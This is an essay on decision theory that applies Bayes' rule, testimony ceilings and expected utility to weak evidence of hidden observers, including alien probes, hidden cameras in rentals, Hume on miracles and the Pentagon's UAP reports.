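# How to act on weak evidence that a hidden observer is watching

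## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A hidden observer is an agent that watches, and may intervene, while trying to go unnoticed. Examples include secret police and a landlord who hides a camera in a smoke alarm. Aliens secretly visiting Earth would also qualify, as would whoever runs the world if it is a simulation. Deciding how to act on weak evidence that such an observer exists is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

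The economist Tyler Cowen posed the extraterrestrial version of this question in April 2026 in a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *How should you change your life decisions if we are being watched*. He asked which of your decisions should change if alien drone probes are watching us. He had tried the question on a few people and got "either no answer or very exaggerated answers".

His cue was a remark by Tim Burchett, a Republican congressman from Tennessee. Burchett sits on the House Task Force on the Declassification of Federal Secrets, which covers unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP, the official American term for UFOs). He made the remark on the TV channel Newsmax on 1 April, according to IBTimes UK's *Congressman Claims He Saw Alien Reports That Could 'Unglue' the Nation* (2026), and Mediaite's *Tim Burchett Says America Would Become 'Unglued'* quotes it at length. Burchett said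 that "just about every alphabet agency" had briefed him and that anyone who saw the same material would "be up at night worrying about or thinking about this stuff". He did not say what the material was.

Burchett had predicted sleepless nights, but within days he was telling people not to worry. He told the entertainment outlet TMZ that he saw no danger, because beings with such powers "could have destroyed us with a blink of an eye" and had not, as The Blaze's *Burchett claims alien 'machinery' could destroy us* (2026) reported on 8 April. He had made the same argument in an earlier interview, saying that they "would have barbecued us a long time ago", according to CBS News' *UFO is "moving at hundreds of miles an hour underwater"*. The Cipher Brief's *Dead Drop* reports that he repeated the line to the broadcaster Piers Morgan later in April.

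Burchett's evidence is mostly secondhand. He told TMZ about an official who had described strange machinery to him: "This is what the guy told me." Womack (2026), in *Rep Tim Burchett convinced that aliens exist*, reports that when Morgan asked Burchett whether he had ever seen irrefutable evidence of alien life, he replied that he had not personally seen any unidentifiable craft. He based his belief on official briefings, video and pictures that officials had shown him, and what pilots had told him. The public has less evidence, because it has only his word that the briefings were alarming.

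### The possible responses

Cowen considers many responses. He grants that a person may first react with terror, but thinks it has to give way to something more constructive. He does not recommend praying to the aliens as gods. He finds it mostly defensible to change nothing, on the grounds that the aliens have probably not been interfering in earthly affairs, or have been interfering so steadily that one's present course already allows for it. Still, he doubts that a true marginalist (an economist who thinks in terms of small adjustments) would make no adjustment at all after such radical news. If nothing else, other people will eventually react, and one will have to respond to them.

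Cowen also considers small adjustments, such as writing more about aliens now to gain status when the truth comes out, buying more insurance (although "against what exactly?"), holding more defence stocks, or perhaps consuming more. He settles on slightly lower ambition. Several of these adjustments are bets on how people will react. Defence stocks, for example, go up if governments become alarmed, which can happen even if the probes do not exist.

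Most of the list reduces to three responses, though the labels are not Cowen's. *Fear* means treating the possible observer as a threat, with distress or expensive defence. *No change* means keeping the plans one would have had without the report. *Accommodation* means adjusting plans or conduct to what the observer might do or want, and it ranges from contributing slightly less to the space programme to outright worship. A person can combine any of these with *inquiry*, which means spending some time or money on finding out more. Inquiry is worthwhile when the answer could change what the person does next.

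People who accept Cowen's supposition that alien probes are watching us can still reach opposite conclusions. Disassociated's *Forget artificial intelligence, aliens may usurp humanity instead* (2026) argues that if aliens may want to wipe us out or confine us, humanity should be more ambitious and work harder. The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about what the aliens intend, which the supposition doesn't specify.

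### Existence, intervention and concern

When people say "we are being watched", they tend to assume two further claims besides *existence*, the claim that an observer is here. *Intervention* is the claim that the observer acts on our affairs as well as watching them. *Concern* is the claim that it prefers that we act in some ways rather than others, so that what we do could affect what it does.

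Life existing somewhere in the universe is a very different claim from a probe being overhead, and a person can think the first likely and the second absurd. But the two are easy to confuse. In February 2026 Barack Obama said of aliens on a podcast that "they're real, but I haven't seen them", and people on social media took this as an announcement. Fortune's *Obama clarifies he saw no contact with aliens* (2026) reports that he explained days later that he had seen no evidence that aliens "have made contact with us".

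An observer can also be present and do nothing. Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias quotes Cowen's sketch of such a case, in which unmanned probes follow general instructions to seek out major power sources, send information back and "run away fast" if anyone approaches. The Common Reader's *A simple question about space aliens* takes up an earlier puzzle of Cowen's, which asked what decisions would change if you expected "non-hostile but highly disruptive aliens" within ten years. He stipulated that the aliens will disrupt our lives and that they mean no harm, whereas the drone question leaves both points open.

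Intervention and concern can also occur separately. A road crew that digs up your street intervenes in your life with no interest in how you behave. An anthropologist may care a great deal about how the people in a village behave, yet make it a rule never to interfere.

The responses depend on different claims. Fear of attack makes sense only if the observer intervenes in harmful ways. Prayer makes sense only if all three claims are true and the person has some knowledge of what the observer likes. If the observer is a probe that only takes notes, the natural response is to change nothing, unless a person minds the note-taking itself.

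Each added claim lowers the probability that all the claims are true. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1 percent chance that an observer is here, a 20 percent chance that it intervenes if it is here, and a 25 percent chance that it cares about our conduct if it intervenes. The chance that all three hold is 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 1 in 2,000. Someone who changes their conduct to please the observer is acting on that 1 in 2,000 chance, even if they cite the 1 in 100 chance that an observer is here.

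Cowen's question also assumes that the probes are there, though he does not seem to believe it himself; his post ends, "I guess it is a good thing nobody is watching then." Most people who take such reports at all seriously think a visit is possible but unlikely. The economist Scott Sumner, in a comment at Econlib in June 2021, put the odds that intelligent life is visiting Earth at 1 in 100. Many would go lower, given that the Pentagon's own UAP office reports no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings or technology (Brown 2026, *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*). Deciding what to do at a credence of 1 percent or less is harder than answering Cowen's question, because any adjustment will very probably turn out to have been for nothing. It requires a rule for how far a report should move belief and another for turning belief into action.

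### Bayes' rule and the camera in the rented room

A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The *base rate*, or prior, is the claim's probability before a particular report arrives, estimated from similar cases or general knowledge. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the report. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The *posterior* is the credence after taking the report into account.

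Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse at 7 to 5 to win has a 7 in 12 chance. The rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) derives from the definition of conditional probability, is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

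Suppose you check into a rented room and wonder whether it hides a camera. Say that 1 room in 100 does, which makes the prior odds 1 to 99. You scan the room with your phone and the phone raises an alarm. Sami, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *LAPD*, tested a scanning method of this kind, built on the phone's time-of-flight sensor, with 379 participants. It found 88.9 percent of the hidden cameras, against 46.0 percent for the naked eye. CISO2CISO's *Smartphones now have lasers so we're gonna use them to find voyeurs* gives the false positive rates from the same experiment, along with results for the K18, a commercial detector with two modes. If the false positive rate is the chance of an alarm where there is no camera, the rule gives these results:

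| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Credence after an alarm, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (LAPD) | 88.9% | 16.67% | 5.3 | 5.1% |
| K18, continuous mode | 62.3% | 26.9% | 2.3 | 2.3% |
| K18, blinking mode | 57.7% | 35.2% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| Naked eye | 46.0% | 54.9% | 0.84 | 0.8% |

Of 10,000 rooms, 100 have a camera, and the phone flags about 89 of them. It also flags about 1,650 of the 9,900 rooms without one. So about 89 of every 1,739 alarms, or 5.1 percent, come from a room with a camera. An alarm raises the probability of a camera from 1 percent to about 5 percent, so the room still very probably has none. People who hear "the detector finds 89 percent of cameras" and conclude that an alarm means they are 89 percent likely to be on film have ignored the base rate, which is the share of all rooms that have a camera. This common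 mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

In the bottom row, people searching by eye reported a camera slightly more often where there was none than where there was one. By these figures, such a report should slightly *lower* your credence that a camera is there, even if it is vivid and sincere. A report supports a claim only if it comes more often when the claim is true than when it is false.

The base rate matters just as much, and you have to estimate it yourself. *CamLoPA* (2024), a paper on locating wireless cameras, cites a 2019 survey in which more than 1 in 10 Airbnb guests reported finding one. The share of rooms with a camera is probably well below that, because a guest may have stayed in dozens of rentals and may have mistaken something else for a camera. But if the prior were 1 in 10, the rule would give a 37 percent chance of a camera after the same phone alarm.

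A phone scan that finds nothing is also evidence. The likelihood ratio is 11.1 percent divided by 83.3 percent, or about 0.13, which lowers the credence from 1 percent to roughly 0.13 percent. The credence does not reach zero because a scan can miss a camera. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of the security questions that people put to chatbots, includes a checklist of what phone scans can miss, such as wired, offline and powered-off cameras. An observer who knows how you search will favour devices that your search misses.

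Burchett's arguments are claims about likelihood ratios, and the rule makes them easier to judge. He asks why some of the best pilots in the world would risk their reputations with such stories. That risk makes it less likely that they are lying, but it does little to rule out honest mistakes, since a pilot who has misjudged a balloon is just as sincere. *Government withholding information on UFOs from the public, GOP rep says* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reports an interview in which Burchett argues by elimination. He says the objects are not American, Russian or Chinese, and sees only one option left. But the bottom half of the ratio has to cover every way the report could come about if the claim is false, and his list omits sensor faults and stories that grew in the retelling.

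His reassurance is better supported. If nine in ten hostile observers with such powers would have struck by now, then the lack of an attack favours a harmless observer over a hostile one by about ten to one. If hostile observers tend to be patient, it favours neither by much. It also isn't evidence that an observer exists, because we would expect no attack if nobody were watching.

### Expected utility

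Deciding what to do takes more than beliefs. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to get from beliefs to a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its basic slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". A *utility* is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for the person choosing. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In this form, the theory is about how people should choose, not how they do.

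In the rented room example, a stay on camera might have a utility of −200 and the nuisance of changing rooms a utility of −5. The new room carries the usual 1 percent risk of a camera. Before any alarm, staying has an expected utility of 0.01 × −200, or −2, and moving has one of −7, so you should stay. After the phone's alarm, the expected utility of staying falls to 0.051 × −200, or about −10.2, while that of moving is still −7, so you should ask for another room even though you are 95 percent sure that the old one has no camera. If you disliked cameras less and a stay on camera were worth only −50, you should stay despite the same alarm and the same 5 percent probability.

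The camera case is easier because researchers can hide cameras, count the alarms and measure everything except how the guest feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to expected utility theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Two of these apply directly to alien probes. No trial has measured how often true and false reports of probes occur, so any credence is imprecise. And some of the outcomes that people imagine, such as the end of humanity, are bad enough to dominate a calculation even when every other number in it is small.

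## How far a report should change belief

No trial has measured the probabilities for alien visitors, so anyone applying Bayes' rule to them has to estimate every input. The philosopher Magnus Vinding did this in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (2023) for the hypothesis that advanced aliens, or machines descended from them, are on or around Earth. He warns that his figures are very loose.

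His prior is 1 percent, which he gets by multiplying two guesses. He gives a 10 percent chance that at least one alien civilisation could have reached us by now, and a 10 percent chance that, if one could, it has a presence here. As a check, he asks how likely humans would be to keep probes around other planets with life once they had the technology, and again gets roughly 10 percent.

He then estimates what people would see if the aliens were here. He gives a 10 percent chance to no trace at all, 30 percent to occasional sightings that never amount to proof, and about 60 percent to something unmistakable. Nothing unmistakable has happened, so he works out the other two cases. If nobody has ever seen a truly unusual object, the evidence is about ten times likelier without aliens (98 percent) than with them (10 percent), and the credence falls to 0.1 percent. If people do occasionally see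 truly unusual objects, the evidence is twenty times likelier with aliens (30 percent) than without them (1.5 percent, which allows for secret human aircraft and the like), and the credence rises to about 17 percent.

Robin Hanson, an economist, starts lower. He argues for a prior of at least 1 in 10,000, based on a story with four steps:

1. Life began on some older world, and rocks carried it to the cluster of young stars in which the Sun formed.
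2. One of the Sun's sibling stars produced a long-lived advanced civilisation long before now.
3. That civilisation chose not to expand, and travelled here long ago to make sure that we don't either.
4. While it waits, it allows or stages the kind of encounter that people report as UFOs.

Hanson gives each step at least a 10 percent chance if the steps before it happened, and four factors of 10 percent multiply to 1 in 10,000. He regards this as a minimum. Putting it into Vinding's calculation gives the last column here:

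| What people have seen | Likelihood ratio | Credence from a 1% prior | Credence from a 0.01% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing truly unusual | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Occasional truly unusual objects | 20 | 17% | 0.2% |

Two people with the same sightings and the same likelihoods end up at different probabilities, one at about 1 in 6 and the other at 1 in 500, only because they started with different priors.

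The 0.2 percent is slightly lower than Hanson's estimates imply, because the calculation counts one factor twice. His fourth step is the chance that aliens who are here would show themselves in glimpses, and Vinding's 30 percent estimates the same thing. Using Hanson's first three steps as the prior (1 in 1,000) and his fourth as the likelihood (10 percent, against 1.5 percent without aliens) gives 0.7 percent, which is still far below 17 percent.

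Vinding thinks our evidence looks more like the bottom row. He cites the 2004 encounter between US Navy pilots from the carrier *Nimitz* and an object that he doubts was a bird, balloon, helicopter or drone. But the bottom row assumes that the objects were truly unusual, and the public has only reports of unusual objects. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 10 chance that at least one sighting involved a truly unusual object. Your credence should then be a weighted average of his two results, 0.1 × 17 percent plus 0.9 × 0.1 percent, so decades of UFO reports would have raised it from 1 percent to about 1.8 percent.

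### The case for a far lower prior

Vinding admits that even 1 percent feels extremely high, and there are good arguments for going much lower than Hanson's minimum.

The universe looks empty, which is evidence against advanced aliens being common. A civilisation able to reach Earth could probably also build things visible from far away, and it would be odd if every such civilisation chose not to. Vinding replies that light from distant galaxies is old, so it would not yet show a recent civilisation, and he thinks advanced civilisations may have strategic reasons to stay inconspicuous. He therefore gives at least a 5 percent chance that we would see roughly what we do see even if there were one advanced civilisation for every hundred large galaxies. Even on his estimate, if an empty-looking sky is nearly certain when aliens are rare, seeing one shifts the odds against common aliens by a factor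 of up to twenty.

Another argument is that several of the steps that led to intelligent life seem to have happened only once on Earth, which suggests that they are hard. Vinding points out that a step may happen only once because the first success takes over the niche, and that the Milky Way may have 300 million habitable planets. But the number of planets doesn't settle much, because nobody knows how likely each step is. Suppose intelligence takes five hard steps. If each has a 1 in 10 chance on a habitable planet, 300 million planets would produce about 3,000 intelligent species. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, the expected number is 0.03, so we are probably alone in the galaxy.

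The strongest argument is about behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that a civilisation able to cross interstellar space could watch us with robots the size of bacteria. If it wanted to hide, we wouldn't see it. If it wanted to help and didn't mind being seen, people would not be dying of cancer. If it wanted neither, it would have taken the Solar System apart for materials. Only a narrow set of goals would lead it to stay hidden but occasionally fly large, visible craft. Hanson answers that human societies constantly do things that seem to serve no purpose, so we shouldn't be confident about what aliens would do. This supports being uncertain, but it doesn't support a figure of 10 percent, because not knowing which of thousands of possible behaviours to expect suggests a small probability for any one of them.

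Vinding also replies that aliens who take solar systems apart cannot have come here, because we exist, so quiet aliens make up a larger share of the visitors we might have. This is true, but it doesn't make a visit more likely. Imagine 10,000 planets like Earth. Aliens reach 100 of them, destroy 99 and quietly watch the last. The people on the 9,901 surviving planets can be sure that any visitors they have are quiet, but their chance of having visitors is only 1 in 9,901.

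If each of Hanson's four steps had a 1 percent chance, his prior would be 1 in 100 million, and Vinding's truly unusual sightings would raise it only to 1 in 5 million. Nothing we know about aliens rules out a prior that low, but holding one takes a lot of confidence in your own reasoning. If you think there is even 1 chance in 100 that Vinding's 1 percent is the right figure, your prior should be at least 1 percent of 1 percent, or 1 in 10,000. To hold a prior of 1 in a billion, you would have to think there is less than 1 chance in 10 million that he is right. A prior somewhat below 1 in 10,000 is easy to defend, but not one so low that no report could ever matter.

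### The ceiling on testimony

However the prior comes out, there is a limit to how far a report can raise it. Let r be the probability that mistakes, hoaxes and garbled stories would produce such a report if there were no observer. That is the bottom half of the likelihood ratio. The top half is a probability too, so it can't be more than 1. Therefore:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/r

If a report like this appears one time in ten when no one is watching, it can multiply the odds that someone is watching by at most ten, even if a real observer would always produce the report. The table gives the highest credence that such a report can justify.

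| Chance of such a report with no observer (r) | Prior of 1 in 100 | Prior of 1 in 10,000 | Prior of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.011% | 0.00011% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9.1% | 0.1% |

To make the observer more likely than not, r has to be smaller than the prior, or very nearly so.

It is easy to underestimate r. A particular pilot is unlikely to misjudge a particular balloon, but there are many pilots and the news carries the strange stories, so you are almost certain to hear about some pilot who did. r should therefore be the chance that a report as good as this one would have reached you even if there were no observer. If that chance is 90 percent, the report is almost no evidence of an observer, however honest the pilot is.

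Retelling also raises r, even if nobody in the chain lies. Burchett heard about the strange machinery from an official. Suppose, with invented figures, that the official's source had a 1 percent chance of giving a false account, and that each of two retellings had a 5 percent chance of turning an ordinary story into a strange one. The chance of a false story at the end is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 11 percent, which lowers the ceiling on the likelihood ratio from 100 to about 9.

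### Hume, Price and the lottery

The idea of weighing a report against the chance that it is false goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume's 1748 essay on miracles. If someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, Hume asks whether it is more likely that the person is lying or has been fooled, or that the event happened. He will believe the witness only if the falsehood of the testimony "would be more miraculous, than the event which he relates".

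Richard Price, the minister who prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication, thought Hume was wrong about miracles. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, finds that Price wrote roughly half of the essay himself, and that one of his motives was to refute Hume. Price argued that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". He said that if a witness with no motive to deceive is wrong one time in ten, her word makes any event 90 percent likely, however improbable it was beforehand.

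A lottery example seems to support him. *Hume's Abject Failure* (Earman, 2000) presents the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's analysis of the case. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces that number 79 has won. The prior probability that 79 would win was 1 in 1,000, but you should now be 90 percent sure that it did. Newspaper readers routinely believe lottery results on this basis, and rightly so.

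Now an urn with 1 white ball and 999 black ones replaces the tickets. The same witness, still wrong one time in ten, says the ball she saw was white. The prior is again 1 in 1,000, but the probability that she is right is now only 1 in 112.

The difference lies in r. When the lottery witness makes a mistake, she could name any of 999 wrong numbers, so r, the chance that she wrongly names 79, is about 1 in 10,000. When the urn witness mistakes a black ball, she can only say "white", so r is 1 in 10. Price's result also fails for the lottery if the witness has bet on 79 and names it whenever she gets the number wrong. Then r is 1 in 10 again, and the probability that 79 really won falls from 90 percent to 1 in 112. To rule this out, Price stipulated that the witness had no motive to deceive.

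Millican (2025) corrects Hume's rule for testimony in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*. Hume compared the probability of the event with the probability that the witness is wrong in any way, which would have us disbelieve reports of lottery results. Under the corrected rule, testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of *that particular event* would be less probable than the event itself. Millican adds that this rule can't dismiss all miracle reports at once. Judging them requires looking at how often people falsely report that kind of event.

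The urn is the better comparison for alien craft. Decades of films and news stories have made pilots who misjudge a light in the sky especially likely to take it for an alien craft, though in principle they could take it for anything. Price's point applies to details that a mistake would be unlikely to produce. If one witness described markings on a craft, and another who had never heard the description drew the same markings, r would be tiny, as it is for ticket 79.

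In early editions of his essay, Hume claimed that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to" a probability. In 1768, the year after Price published his reply, Hume weakened this to "has ever amounted to". Earman thinks it unclear whether Price's reply prompted the change. The later wording is a claim about past testimony, so anyone can check it case by case.

### Why stronger evidence can point to deception

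Even evidence that chance and honest error could not explain often fails to get past the ceiling. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), shows why.

His example is a reported telepathy experiment. Gloria Stewart guessed cards 37,100 times, with a 1 in 5 chance of being right each time. By luck alone, she would be expected to get about 7,420 right, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly got 9,410 right, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the expected number. If luck and telepathy were the only possible explanations, then starting from almost any prior, you would give telepathy a probability with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

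Jaynes was unmoved because the score has other possible explanations. Someone may have kept poor records or left out Stewart's bad days. She may have used a small mirror, or the experimenters may have made up the results. He calls all of these "deception", intentional or not. A sensational score is about as likely under deception as under telepathy, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Suppose your prior is 1 in 1,000 for deception and 1 in a million for telepathy, and luck accounts for the rest. The score rules out luck. Deception is still a thousand times more likely than telepathy, so you end up 99.9 percent sure of deception and 0.1 percent sure of telepathy. Your credence in telepathy has risen a thousandfold, but another 37,100 guesses in the same laboratory will not raise it further. If anything about the result fits deception better than telepathy, such as a suspiciously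 steady score, more results like it will lower that credence.

Hanson, in *UFOs Show Govt. Competence As Either Surprisingly High Or Low* (2021), reaches a similar conclusion about UFOs. He sorts the explanations into honest mistakes, secret government technology, hoaxes and lies, and aliens. He accepts that mistakes explain most reports. But in the few hardest cases, he thinks the witnesses are too sober, numerous and well placed to be mistaken, and the reported accelerations are far beyond what any government could achieve. This leaves him torn between aliens and a hoax that some large organisation, probably a government, has kept going for decades. He initially found both implausible. The quality of the testimony is evidence against error, but it doesn't help distinguish aliens from a well-funded hoax.

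Hanson may also have dismissed mistakes as an explanation too quickly. Even if every one of many thousands of reports is a mistake, the ten hardest to explain will still be baffling. A commenter on his post adds that an object that seems to break the laws of physics is more likely to be a sensor fault than one that seems to obey them.

Jaynes admits that sceptics who reason this way can be wrong. In Laplace's youth, educated people dismissed the idea that stones fall from the sky as folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in France in 1803 left fragments that scientists could study. Jaynes had a milder experience of the same kind when he and a colleague developed a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude, and at first nobody believed them. He thought people would have been readier to believe a claim of a 50 percent improvement. They won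 people over by giving away the software, so that doubters could try it on their own data. In both cases, people were persuaded by evidence that deception could not easily have produced. Nobody outside the room can check Burchett's briefings, so they do not provide evidence of this kind.

### Ten witnesses and one source

Independent witnesses provide much stronger evidence together than most people expect. If each is more likely to testify when the event happened than when it didn't, each report has a likelihood ratio above 1, and these ratios multiply. Earman points out that this works even with witnesses who usually raise a false alarm when nothing has happened, provided they are even more likely to raise the alarm when something has, and there are enough of them.

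Suppose each witness has a 90 percent chance of reporting a craft if there was one and a 10 percent chance if there wasn't. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 9. Ten independent reports have a combined ratio of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, which would overcome almost any prior in this debate.

But suppose all ten are repeating one person. Then they all speak if that person does and stay silent if not, so together they have a ratio of 9, the same as one witness. Usually we don't know whether witnesses share a source, and a small suspicion is enough to do most of the damage:

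| Chance that the ten share a source | Likelihood ratio of all ten reports | Credence from a prior of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 billion | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 354 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 40 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 12 | 0.12% |
| 100% | 9 | 0.09% |

The 1 percent row follows from the same rule, though it may look wrong. If there was no craft, ten independent people would almost never all make the same mistake (1 chance in 10 billion). The chance that all ten relied on one source and it was wrong is much higher, at 1 percent of 10 percent, or 1 in 1,000. So if the ten are wrong, it is almost certainly because they shared a source, and r can't fall below 1 in 1,000 however many people join them.

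Ten members of Congress who come out of the same briefing alarmed can all confirm what they were told, but together they count as at most one witness to the events described. The same applies to ten news articles about one interview. It helps to ask what each witness saw or heard first-hand before adding them up.

The shared source behind several reports can be a television programme, or perhaps a tendency of the human brain. Many Americans say that aliens have abducted them, and they often draw similar captors and describe similar medical examinations. Earman takes the similarity as a sign that they have watched the same television programmes. He adds that even people who had never met or seen such programmes might not be independent, because human brains could be prone to the same strange experiences. Hundreds of millions of such witnesses would not convince him, but pieces of a flying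 saucer might. He refuses to set his prior at zero, because then no evidence could change his mind.

Earman also doubts whether these witnesses meet the minimum standard of being more likely to report an abduction when one has happened than when none has. If they fall below it, each additional report makes an abduction less likely. The people who searched for cameras by eye fell below the equivalent standard, with a likelihood ratio of 0.84. If ten independent searchers all reported a camera in the same room, the odds that it contained one would fall to about a sixth of their previous value.

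Hume seems to have given more weight to reports that were independent of each other. He would believe that the whole earth was dark for eight days in 1600 if writers in every language and travellers from every country agreed on it. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died and come back a month later, even if her doctors, her court and Parliament all swore to it. A court can stage a death, but it is hard to see how writers and travellers from all over the world could have arranged to agree.

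### What silence is worth

Most of the time there is no report, and that is evidence too, as a clean phone scan was in the rented room. The lack of a report counts heavily against an observer that would be easy to notice. But if the observer is trying to hide, perhaps to avoid disturbing what it is studying, a lack of reports is roughly what we would expect whether or not it is there.

Vinding gives visiting aliens only a 10 percent chance of leaving no trace, so the absence of any trace lowers his credence in them from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 90 percent should lower theirs only from 1 percent to about 0.9 percent.

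A long silence is only limited evidence that no one is watching. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an observer, who is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful observer never slips, while a careless one has a 10 percent chance of giving itself away each year. After ten years without a slip, the chance that someone is watching falls to about 0.7 percent. After fifty years it is about 0.5 percent, and more silence will barely lower it, because a careless observer has already been nearly ruled out and a careful one would never slip.

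A lack of sightings can lower the probability that an observer is here or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. Mistakes and hoaxes produce sightings whether or not an observer is here, and an observer can only add to them, so a lack of sightings is never more likely with an observer than without one. The exception is an observer who also prevents mistakes and hoaxes, but then we would expect a shortage of UFO stories, and there isn't one.

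Under Bayes' rule, if a piece of evidence would raise your credence, its absence must lower it. Some people still argue that seeing nothing shows how well the aliens hide. If an empty sky makes them more confident that aliens are there, seeing an alien spacecraft would have to make them less confident. But when someone has removed a file that an archive should hold, the gap is itself evidence, and its strength depends on how often files go missing for ordinary reasons.

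If an observer hides perfectly, nothing we see here depends on whether it is watching, so every sighting, and every absence of one, has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. But evidence from elsewhere can still change the prior. If biologists found that the steps to intelligent life were far harder than Vinding assumes, his 10 percent chance that anyone could have reached us would fall, and so would the chance of a perfectly hidden visitor. Both would rise if astronomers found signs of old civilisations around nearby stars.

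Perfect concealment is also an extra claim. Adding it to the belief that aliens are here protects that belief from future evidence, but makes it less probable from the start. If there is a 1 percent chance that aliens are here and a 10 percent chance that aliens who are here would leave no trace, the chance that traceless aliens are here is 0.1 percent.

Anyone who claims that the observer hides perfectly also has to give up the evidence that most believers rely on, because such an observer leaves nothing for pilots to film or officials to describe in a briefing. Burchett's reports can support the idea of an observer that sometimes slips or shows itself, but if the aliens hide perfectly, something else alarmed him.

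## What investigated reports turned out to be

How strongly testimony can support the existence of a hidden observer depends on how often strange reports arise without one. American officials have counted reports of strange objects in the sky since the late 1940s. The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which the Pentagon launched in 2022 to meet a demand from Congress, now investigates them.

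AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, published in July 2026, covers June 2024 to May 2025. In that year AARO received 319 new reports and explained 114 of them. It also explained 256 older cases. All 370 had ordinary causes. Most were satellites, and the rest included balloons, birds, aircraft, drones, one rocket launch and one person flying a jet pack. At the end of May 2025 AARO held 1,870 reports in all.

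In 238 of the 370 cases, the cause was a satellite flare, which is sunlight reflected off a satellite towards the observer. Pilots see many of these flares, which can be many times brighter than the stars and last for several minutes. Civilian pilots tended to estimate that the strange lights they reported were at 45,000 to 60,000 feet, but many were satellites, which are at least five times higher. Burchett's point about pilots risking their reputations applies to these reports too, but the pilots were still wrong about what they saw.

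The year before was similar, according to AARO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*:

| What happened to the new reports | May 2023 to June 2024 | June 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AARO explained them as ordinary objects | 292 (39%) | 117 (37%) |
| AARO archived them for lack of data | 444 (59%) | 191 (60%) |
| AARO sent them for further analysis | 21 (3%) | 9 (3%) |
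| AARO merged them with other reports | none listed | 2 (1%) |
| Total | 757 | 319 |

The 117 includes three cases that were still waiting for the director's approval.

### What zero in 370 can show

None of the 370 cases turned out to be exotic, meaning beyond known technology and known natural phenomena. If exotic objects cause a share p of all cases, and the 370 are a random sample, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^370. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.8 percent, so you could rule out any larger share with 95 percent confidence.

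That result is weaker than it sounds, because a share of 0.8 percent would still mean 15 exotic objects among AARO's 1,870 reports, and a single alien craft would mean aliens are here. It matters mainly to people who expected exotic objects to be fairly common. Someone who thought they caused 1 case in 100 should change their mind a good deal, since at that rate there was only a 2.4 percent chance of finding none in 370. Someone who thought they caused 1 case in 10,000 has learned almost nothing, because the chance of finding none was 96 percent.

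A bigger problem is that the 370 resolved cases are not a random sample. Analysts resolve a case by matching it to something known, such as a balloon in the video or a satellite in the right part of the sky. They have no catalogue of alien craft to match sightings against, so a real alien craft would probably stay in the archive or go to specialists for further analysis, and it would not appear among the resolved cases.

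Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases are exotic, and that analysts can resolve 37 percent of the ordinary cases but only 1 percent of the exotic ones. They will resolve about 366 cases, with a 90 percent chance that none of these is exotic. Finding none is therefore almost as likely as it would be if there were no exotic cases.

The flares are better evidence. AARO resolved only 114 new reports that year, so at least 124 of the 238 flares came from its backlog. According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, AARO could identify them because it had new software that models satellites in three dimensions. These were ordinary objects that had gone unexplained only because nobody had the right tool. This is a reason to expect more ordinary objects among the remaining cases, though it is weaker evidence about those that look nothing like a flare, such as a metallic sphere in daylight.

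In the earlier year, American forces sent in 100 reports from the seas of East Asia and 57 from the Middle East. AARO explained 53 as balloons, drones or satellites, and provisionally attributed two more to satellite flares. It archived the other 102 for lack of information. So in these two regions, AARO found an ordinary explanation, at least provisionally, for every report it had enough information to investigate.

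### Why "unresolved" does not mean "anomalous"

AARO archives a case when it has too little data to tell whether the object did anything unusual. "The Pentagon cannot explain it" usually means that the file lacks information, though people often hear it as a description of the object. About a quarter of the 319 new reports didn't even have enough information to work out the object's shape.

The fact that a report was archived is at most weak evidence of an exotic cause. On any reasonable view, nearly all reports have ordinary causes, and about 60 percent of reports are archived. So even if every report with an exotic cause were archived, learning that a report was archived could multiply the odds of an exotic cause by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Only about 3 percent of reports are sent for further analysis, so learning that a report was sent could multiply the odds by up to 35. If the odds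 for a typical report were one in a million, that would raise them to only about 1 in 28,000.

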